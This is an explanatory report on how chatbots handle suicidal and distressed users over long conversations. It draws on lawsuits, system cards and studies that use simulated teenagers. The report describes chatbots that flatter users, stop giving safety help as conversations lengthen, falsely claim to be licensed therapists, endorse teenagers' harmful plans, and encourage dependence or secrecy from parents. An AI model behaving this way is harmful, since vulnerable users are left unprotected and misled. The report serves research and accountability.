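A negligence claim can succeed even if nobody intended users to become dependent. It depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was, so it matters when the research appeared. Researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2022 and linked it to human preference data by 2023, before GPT-4o existed. There was less research on attachment. Work from 2024 described something like grief among Replika users after the app removed erotic role-play, but the goodbye study and the four-week trial appeared only after Setzer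 and Raine had died. Both studies were public by the time Habib had the conversations described in his family's suit.

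## Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer its safeguards should have prevented, which is close to what the Raines allege.

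The statement leaves out how much the safeguards weaken and when OpenAI discovered the problem. The date matters for judging whether the harm was foreseeable. Some warning was public by 2023. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, points out that in a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the troubling replies came late in the conversation.

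### What changes as a conversation grows

Developers mostly use short examples, often a single message and a good reply, to teach a model to handle dangerous requests. That gives them little control over what the model does at the two-hundredth message. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a simulated user kept pressing three small open models for harmful information. The share of safe replies fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% after about 50 replies.

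The chatbot's earlier replies also influence its next one, because the model continues whatever conversation it is given. After fifty intimate, agreeable replies, another is likely, and a sudden suggestion to see a doctor would not fit with the rest.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested whether a single reply affects the chatbot's later ones. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. They then replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy. The effect was small but did not measurably fade during that time.

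*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open models was from the state typical of a helpful assistant. The models stayed close to that state in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. In a separate test, models that were further from it answered harmful questions more often. The user's latest message largely predicted how far from that state the model would be in its next reply. The drift may come mostly from users' messages becoming more personal, and less from a tendency of the model to keep drifting once it has started.

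A model's instructions can also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) placed statements up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and invented conversations, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The models' scores, which counted both missed cases and false alarms, fell in every model family as the statements appeared later. The clinicians scored the same at 200 turns as at the start. Repeating the instructions to twelve of the best models typically recovered 89% of their loss on therapy transcripts, so these models still had most of their ability to detect suicidal thoughts.

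Models show a similar pattern on ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models did 39% worse on average when the user supplied the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. They tended to guess early what the user wanted and then rely on that guess. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also attribute the drop in performance to misunderstanding rather than lack of ability, and they reduced it considerably. A chatbot that assumes early on that a teenager just wants a sympathetic listener could likewise keep relying on that assumption.

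Fictional framing can also weaken safeguards, including on role-play services. In a very long conversation, the earliest messages may also drop out of the text the model receives.

### Distress in small pieces

People who are struggling often reveal it through passing remarks, none of which would be alarming on its own. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested how chatbots handle this. They worked with three mental health support workers to write a 21-message conversation in which a user asks everyday questions, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of either depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, these included bad sleep, a poor appetite and withdrawal from other people. In one version all five signs came in the last message, and in the other they came one at a time,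 every fifth message.

Two of the support workers decided how strong the chatbot's last reply should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table gives the share of conversations in which the reply was at least that strong.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
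| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response whether or not the signs were spread out. Only one worker lowered the standard for spread-out signs, and only in one of the nine scenarios.

Despite its low score, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs of distress, but usually too mildly for the support workers. Grok 4.3 did worse, failing to acknowledge the distress in 57%. The researchers scored only the last reply, so a chatbot that had suggested help earlier got no credit for it. The scripted user also never responded to the chatbot's questions. Even so, the difference between the Claude models and the rest suggests that a large drop is avoidable. Peart and colleagues think the difference may come from Anthropic's guidelines, which ask Claude to look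 after the user's interests beyond the immediate request, but they could not test this.

People also make the mistake of judging risk from the latest incident alone. Peart and colleagues cite British reviews of domestic killings in which the police had sometimes done this. In six of the reviews, practitioners said that looking at the earlier assessments together might have changed their view of the risk.

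### Filters that read messages and filters that read conversations

Besides training the chatbot, companies run classifiers, separate models that score text or images for dangerous content. The system blocks or flags whatever scores above a threshold the company chooses.

A message-level filter scores each message on its own. It is fast and needs little computing power, but it gives "I gave my guitar to my cousin" the same low score after a chat about tidying a bedroom as after three weeks of despairing messages. A conversation-level filter reads the whole exchange, or a running summary of it, and can treat the two cases differently. It needs more computing power, and someone has to decide how long an old remark should affect the assessment, since the user may have been joking or may since have recovered.

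Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested chatbots rather than filters, but their results show how much seeing earlier messages can help. They wrote eight five-message scripts in which the risk of suicide gradually became clear, and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The chatbots recommended suitable help in time in 10 of 24 cases when they saw only the current message, 21 when all the user's messages so far were gathered into one prompt, and only 12 in a normal conversation. The gathered prompt also told the chatbots to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the improvement. ChatGPT did equally well with the gathered prompt and in a normal conversation.

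According to the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine*, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It scored the last photograph Raine uploaded, on the day he died, at 0%.

These are the plaintiffs' figures, and it is unclear when they were produced. The complaint says that OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time, but it attributes the 0% figure to the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The family's lawyers could have run the messages through it after Raine's death. If the scores were produced during the conversations, OpenAI's computers held hundreds of warnings while he was alive; otherwise, the scores show only what its tool could have found.

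The figures suggest two weaknesses. First, a filter that looked only at the last photograph would have lacked the months of messages that explained it. In its August statement, OpenAI blamed most such gaps on classifiers that underestimate severity and said it was adjusting its thresholds, but no threshold would catch a score of zero. Second, nobody seems to have added up the scores. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A weekly count would have revealed this rise and could have prompted a stronger response or an alert to a person. The parents also allege, but have yet to prove, that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations and chose not to do so for suicide risk.

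OpenAI has since moved towards detecting risk across whole conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a separate model records earlier warning signs in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats for a limited time.

### A small error rate over 300 replies

Even a chatbot that did not get worse with length would be more likely to fail at some point in a longer conversation. Suppose that each reply is safe with a probability of 99.5%, which would look excellent in a test of single replies. If the replies are independent of one another, like coin tosses, the chance that all 300 are safe is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 22%. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore

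1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

The complaint says that Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. About half of those would have been ChatGPT's replies, so at that rate it would have sent 300 replies in less than a day.

Replies are not independent, however, because one bad reply makes another more likely. If 99.5% of replies are safe, a conversation of 300 replies contains 1.5 unsafe ones on average. If unsafe replies always came in runs of five, there would be 0.3 runs per conversation on average, and the chance of at least one unsafe reply would fall to about 26%. Risk also differs between users. If all the risk fell on one conversation in ten, about 10% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but those would contain 15 on average.

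Something like this happened in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of AI assistants for older adults. The assistants strayed from their intended role in 455 of 4,338 replies, or about 10%. These lapses occurred in 36% of the 449 sessions, compared with the roughly two-thirds expected if they had been independent.

An error rate that rises during the conversation makes at least one unsafe reply more likely. If the chance of an unsafe reply is 0.5% for each of the first hundred replies, 1% for each of the next hundred and 2% for each of the last hundred, the chance of at least one is 97%. In one type of session in the care study, lapses rose from 3% of replies at the beginning to a peak of 38% a little past the middle.

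The 78% figure is therefore probably too high as an average for all users, since most never discuss a dangerous subject. It is probably too low for a suicidal teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours a day, because both the subject and the length of the conversation raise the error rate above the one in the test.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Kalinich and colleagues found that larger and newer models recognised suicidal thoughts more accurately, although they still became less accurate as conversations grew longer. After 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models compared with the clinicians still outscored the clinicians. But the researchers had told the models to look for suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot helping with an essay has no such instruction. Weilnhammer and colleagues found less concerning behaviour in newer versions from most companies, with xAI's Grok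 as the exception.

OpenAI also reports progress. In 2025 it said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 it said its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. If that means the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate on this test can't have been above 67%. The company had chosen hard cases, so both results may be right, but the first evidently left much of the problem unmeasured.

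Peart and colleagues got their 3% result by testing GPT-5.5 after the May announcement. They ran the model without the system prompt, safety summaries or filters that ChatGPT may add, so their result does not contradict OpenAI's. But it suggests that much of the protection in long conversations has to come from those additions.

The least encouraging evidence concerns OpenAI's own example, a chatbot that gives a hotline at first and later stops being careful. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. All the chatbots recommended outside help when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the user then declined up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help almost every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal.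 In all five product lines that the researchers could compare, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner than the older one, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half.

A chatbot can stop referring a user to outside help and still respond to the danger. While the user was refusing referrals, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could make an isolated teenager more dependent on them. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

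## What companies tested before release and what they missed

OpenAI did not acknowledge until August 2025, more than a year after it released GPT-4o, that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Whether it should have known earlier depends largely on what it tested. Developers usually publish some of their test results with a major release, in a report called a system card or model card. OpenAI has also published a frank review of one failed update, so outsiders can check part of what the families allege. They can check much less about Character.AI, because Megan Garcia's case was settled before a trial could reveal what the company had tested.

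### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, alleges in his *Complaint* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team and compressed months of safety testing into one week. Adam Raine's parents also allege a rushed review. Both suits quote an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

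According to the *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case, OpenAI's preparedness team later described the testing as "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". That team assesses catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. More time for its work would have taught OpenAI little about how GPT-4o would respond to a lonely 16-year-old. Jan Leike, who resigned a few days after the launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", also co-led a team concerned with catastrophic harm. In April 2025, when an interviewer asked Altman about such resignations, he pointed to the company's track record.

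The parents say OpenAI rushed its Model Spec, the written guidelines for how its models should behave, and left contradictory instructions about self-harm in it. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume that users meant well and not to ask what they intended. If the parents are right, a tester posing as a teenager writing a story about suicide might have exposed the conflict quickly. But a later launch date would not have guaranteed that anyone thought to try this.

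OpenAI's later record suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in the following year and evaluated the model before each one. At the end of that year, its release process still had no test for sycophancy and did not incorporate its research on emotional reliance. A longer review in May 2024 would therefore probably have changed little for Raine. The rush may help the families more as evidence of recklessness.

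### A perfect score on self-harm

The Raines also allege that OpenAI judged GPT-4o almost entirely by single-turn tests, which score one reply to one message. They cite the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in the older tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests, which use longer conversations. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression of safety.

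OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, reports the same scores. The table compares GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two, and with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. "Intent" and "instructions" are OpenAI's names for two categories of self-harm content that the older test combined.

| Self-harm test | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
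|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, both categories | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Newer test, intent | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Newer test, instructions | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

OpenAI's recent models answered almost everything in the older test safely, so it no longer helped the company measure progress. The company built the newer test from conversations that resemble real use, most of them with many turns, and deliberately made them harder. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of GPT-4o's drop came from longer conversations and how much from more difficult ones.

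OpenAI built the newer test around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, so a model's score can be much lower than its rate of safe responses in ordinary use. Suppose a model responds safely in 990 of 1,000 conversations, and testers combine its ten failures with 30 difficult conversations that it handled well. The model will score 75% on that test, although it was safe in 99% of conversations in use. GPT-4o's 73.5% therefore does not mean that it gave dangerous answers to a quarter of the people who asked about self-harm.

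The score still suggests a weakness, because GPT-4o gave unsafe replies in the instructions category more than two and a half times as often as either of the other models. If OpenAI had drawn many of the hard cases from GPT-4o's own failures, that would exaggerate the difference, but GPT-4o did nearly as well as o4-mini in the other category.

To produce the scores, OpenAI had a second model read each reply and judge whether it broke the company's content policy. The parents describe the scores as success in "identifying" self-harm, but a chatbot can follow the policy without noticing that the user is in danger, for example by giving a sympathetic reply that contains no instructions and never asks whether the user is safe. A perfect score would therefore not rule out the kind of conversation that Raine had with ChatGPT in late 2024.

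The dates support the parents' case more than the percentages do. OpenAI introduced the newer test with ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, three months after Raine died. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, listed four tests of how the model handled prohibited and harmless requests. One used real ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI selected the 200 in each category whose last user message scored highest for dangerous content. That method would miss a conversation like Raine's last if, as his parents say, his final photograph scored 0%.

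According to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI also used red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They covered self-harm among many other subjects, and some held real-time conversations of several turns in a phone app. This work was exploratory, and much of it was on the new voice features. It's unclear whether anyone played a distressed user for more than a few minutes.

### The April 2025 update

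The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company missing a problem before release. OpenAI described its usual checks in a review published a few days later. The company runs automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff chat with the model to see whether it seems right. Separate safety tests can block a release. Finally, OpenAI tries the model with a small number of users.

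The update did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is harder to excuse than its decision to release the version despite some testers' unease. A company that held back every version somebody disliked would release very little, and OpenAI could not have known at the time that this hunch was better than others. But sycophancy was already a well-known problem, and OpenAI discouraged it in its own guidelines. The company had also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, so it had reason to test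 the combination for more than general quality.

OpenAI's safety tests were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though they also covered questions about suicide and health. That focus was poorly suited to detecting the problems with this update, which validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The user was the person at risk, and the model behaved this way without being tricked.

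The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a five-day problem could reach a great many of them.

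Raine died two weeks before the update, and Lines's suicide attempt also came before it, so the update can't have contributed to either. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which it considered more balanced. Raine had presumably used a similar version in his last weeks. His parents' case therefore depends on showing that a version OpenAI considered acceptable was already too agreeable for a suicidal teenager.

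After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials were favourable. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

### GPT-5 and two missing tests

Three months later, in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 without a test for emotional reliance or for signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. The company said in the system card that it was still working on better measures of how the model dealt with distress, so it knew that its testing was incomplete.

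OpenAI created both tests that autumn and applied them to the August version of ChatGPT's default model. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version gave acceptable replies in only 50.7% of cases on emotional reliance and 27.3% on the other test. An updated version, released on 3 October, scored 97.6% and 92.6%. The score on self-harm instructions, which OpenAI had already been testing, rose less, from 80.5% to 89%.

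OpenAI had again chosen cases that its models were handling badly, so the August scores greatly overstate how often ordinary users received bad replies. The October scores may make the newer model look better than it is, because developers who know what a test contains can improve a model on that kind of case more than on others. Even so, the update reached users within seven weeks of the August version, and OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the work. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would consider how difficult the precaution was, and this one seems to have been well within OpenAI's means.

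The scores also depend on the version of the test. When OpenAI reported results for the next model, GPT-5.1, it listed the August model's score on emotional reliance as 68.8%, not the earlier 50.7%. It had warned that the new tests might change. Readers can compare models within one system card, but a higher score in a later card does not prove that a model improved.

Testing does not protect anyone if the company releases the model whatever the result. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before replying, scored 68.4% on the mental health test. That was better than its predecessor's 46.6%, but far below the 88.3% of the faster version released alongside it. OpenAI also saw that GPT-5.1 Thinking had become worse at handling images related to self-harm, and said it was working on improvements. By then, the lawsuit by Raine's parents had made public that he had sent ChatGPT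 photographs of his injuries. OpenAI may have had good reason to think its other safeguards would cover the weakness, but in this case it can't claim that it didn't know about the problem.

### Learning from release

In the same April 2025 interview, Altman defended OpenAI's approach in general terms, saying the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Raine's parents point out that the interview took place on the day their son died, although Altman could not have known about his death.

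This defence has a good deal of truth in it. No company can predict everything that hundreds of millions of people will type, and OpenAI could build its newer self-harm test only because it had difficult conversations from real use to study. The April 2025 update also supports the argument, since two days of public use revealed a problem that OpenAI had not found in weeks of preparation.

But after release, a company learns only about harms that produce some sign, and only if it looks for that sign. Millions of users notice when a chatbot flatters them on every subject, and many find it irritating. A despairing teenager may like a chatbot that agrees with him, and he is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button. His parents may not know about the conversation at all. Unless the company searches its own records for such cases, it may first learn of one from a lawsuit after a death.

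The defence also depends on what OpenAI already knew at each release. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how testers had deliberately prompted an early version of GPT-4 to produce advice or encouragement for self-harm, so OpenAI recognised the basic danger more than a year before GPT-4o. However, the testers were trying to provoke harmful content, and the assessment explicitly set aside the context in which someone might use the model, so it would not have revealed the effects of weeks of sympathetic conversation.

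In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published instructions in its Model Spec for how the model should talk to people about their mental health, including when to offer crisis resources. OpenAI said a year later that personal advice had not been a primary focus, and it may well have underestimated how common such conversations would become. But it had clearly foreseen that they would happen, and it could have tested whether the model followed the instructions over a long conversation.

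The argument was even weaker by August 2025. OpenAI had already rolled back the April update, said that emotional use needed great care and begun research on emotional reliance. Garcia's suit had been public for ten months. OpenAI did not need another release to learn that some users were becoming attached to chatbots, although it might still have needed one to find out which replies made the problem worse.

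### Recent test results

OpenAI's tests have since become more like the conversations the families describe. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast version of ChatGPT's model, OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users who are in distress or becoming dependent, and who respond to what the chatbot writes. The earlier multi-turn tests used fixed conversations and scored only the final reply, but OpenAI now scores every reply.

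For four successive models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the percentage of replies that did not break the company's policies.

| Model | Self-harm, fixed conversations | Self-harm, simulated users | Emotional reliance, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
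| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% | 91.3% | 96.3% |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant because their differences on self-harm and emotional reliance are small enough to be chance. But the share of unsafe replies to simulated users at risk of self-harm rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI does not give the number of conversations, so this rise could also be partly due to chance. Still, a company can miss a decline in safety that builds up over several releases if it compares each model only with the previous one.

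An 8.7% failure rate means about one unsafe reply in every 11 or 12. The simulated users are designed to push the model towards bad replies, so the test is much harder than most real conversations. OpenAI also tried the model with real users before release and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm or emotional reliance. User trials had misled the company in April 2025, but this time it checked whether the replies were safe as well as whether people liked them. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

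OpenAI's voice products have improved more clearly. OpenAI reports that its older voice mode scored 72% for both self-harm and emotional reliance on artificial prompts designed to provoke bad replies. Its replacement, GPT-Live-1, scored 98% for self-harm and 91% for emotional reliance. People had been talking to the older version before it was replaced. A company can't assume that a chatbot that is safe in text will be equally safe when it speaks.

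OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for users under 18 that cover self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes to be minors, or to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. These rules address much of what Garcia says happened to her son on Character.AI. The model scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, but the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the scores don't show how the model treats a 15-year-old ChatGPT mistakes for an adult.

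OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that reveal the user may intend self-harm or violence only when read as a whole, and the model did better than its predecessors. Of OpenAI's published tests, this is the closest to Mathias Habib's case, but it still depends on signs of harmful intent, which by his family's account appeared only near the end.

Anthropic tests Claude's replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm. It writes some messages that show clear risk, some that are harmless, such as questions about prevention research, and some that are ambiguous, such as requests for fiction. It runs these tests without Claude's system prompt. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic said that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its own website. The later Claude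 Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

Changing a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model, so it is a sensible first response. But the change applies only where Anthropic controls the prompt. Another company that builds a companion app on a Claude model writes its own instructions, so its users will have the same protection only if that company knows about the weakness and adds a similar instruction.

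## What independent tests with simulated teenagers found

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests, but anyone can open an account, claim to be 14 and read what the chatbot writes. Doctors, academics and campaign groups have done this repeatedly since 2025. In most of the early tests, adults typed the teenager's messages. Some researchers now have an AI model write them, so they can run thousands of conversations instead of dozens.

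### The most detailed test of current models

In November 2026 a group from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University published *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test with 106 scenarios that twelve clinicians helped design. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated users aged 13 to 17 in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbot configurations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the 32,555 conversations against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot checked for immediate danger and whether it discouraged dependence on itself.

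The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. The failure rate fell to 24.9% with a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager and explained how to treat one. The table shows five of the configurations. "Acute harm" covers suicide, self-harm, abuse, eating disorders and similar dangers, and "relationship" covers romance and emotional dependence.

| Model | Acute harm, no prompt | Acute harm, teen prompt | Relationship, no prompt | Relationship, teen prompt |
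|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.4% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.5% | 10.5% | 25.3% | 2.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high effort | 25.6% | 11.3% | 56.2% | 3.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.4% | 26.7% | 47.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6% | 30.2% | 65.7% | 14.0% |

These rates overstate how often a teenager would meet a given failure in one conversation. Each scenario had about nine versions, in which the teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, and went along with a refusal or argued. If a chatbot failed a criterion in any version, it failed that criterion for the whole scenario. In individual versions where the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rate was 20 to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it. Those figures cover only conversations in which the chatbot had offered help, so they may slightly understate the failure rate.

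The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. However, most of the improved replies on dependence earned only a partial pass, and just 18% fully met the standard. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed near 75%. To pass after recent self-harm, a chatbot had to check for both suicidal intent and injury, with no partial credit, so a sympathetic reply with a helpline number could presumably still fail.

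Failures can differ in seriousness and still count equally, as one failed criterion each. In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about a violent aunt kept asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a diagnosis. The model declined several times, then said that post-traumatic stress disorder was likely. In another, a simulated 14-year-old who had supposedly talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months begged the model to say it loved them, and it eventually did.

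Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply, which gives some idea of why replies fail. Replies failed 66% of the time when the chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan all the necessary steps, and 14% when it planned them all. Some of that difference may arise because risks are easier to notice in easier cases. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Nepal and colleagues found the same weakness in their scripted conversations.

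### Products made for teenagers or for therapy

Mock and colleagues tested models directly, without the alerts and other safeguards that a company may add to its own app. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used the app itself. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising that it would have stronger protections, act less like a friend and notify parents about dangerous chats. The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

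Some protections worked, including the chatbot's refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But when the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, no alert arrived. This failure is serious because the alerts are meant for such conversations. The result may not hold for every account, since an alert system could treat a new account differently from one with months of history.

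For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. They rated Wysa, a popular app that teenagers can download themselves, unacceptable because it missed psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. When they simulated crises on Alongside and Sonar, two apps used in schools, a trained person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Both apps are much smaller than ChatGPT and employ people for this purpose, but they show that a chatbot can bring in another person quickly.

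Common Sense Media's testing institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, although it says it has full control over its findings. It also campaigns for stricter rules, so its overall ratings combine test results with a judgement about how much risk is tolerable for children. The finding that alerts were not sent is easier to check than the overall rating.

### Companion chatbots and general assistants

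The clearest comparison between companion chatbots and general assistants comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025). One researcher played teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use with each of 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was which.

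| Share of conversations | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for more care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, which is a large part of what they offer. Three conversations per chatbot are too few to say much about any one product, but the difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance. Nine of the companion chatbots set a minimum age of 18, so their makers could say that teenagers should not have been using them. Only five of the 15 had a standard process for checking age, and the researchers counted entering a date of birth as a standard process.

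In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers who wanted approval for six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. Ten chatbots offering therapy or companionship endorsed about a third of the proposals (19 of 60 according to the study's text, 20 according to its tables). Nine of the ten endorsed a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room talking only to AI friends. Without that proposal, the rate in the tables falls to 22%. The two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, together endorsed seven or eight of the 12 proposals put to them.

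Two characters on Character.AI told Clark that they were licensed therapists. Megan Garcia alleges that a character falsely told her son, Sewell Setzer, the same thing. Clark's study was published after Setzer died and can't show what he read, but it makes her allegation more believable.

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, a psychiatric research group, also tested companion chatbots in 2025. Futurism reported that they concluded the products, including Character.AI, were not safe for anyone under 18. According to Robb, a Common Sense researcher, testers easily drew the chatbots into explicit sexual exchanges and got past their age checks. In a 2025 investigation by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, adults used Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Mock and colleagues report that characters encouraged these "children" to hide relationships or medical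 decisions from their parents.

Character.AI has since announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, so the 2025 results describe the service before it changed its rules for teenagers. The detailed tests of 2026 mostly cover general assistants and therapy apps, so there is least current evidence about companion chatbots, which did worst.

### Explicit and veiled distress

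Chatbots usually recognise a direct statement about suicide. In a study published in August 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025). The chatbots consistently declined to answer the riskiest questions, which the lead researcher, Ryan McBain, called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

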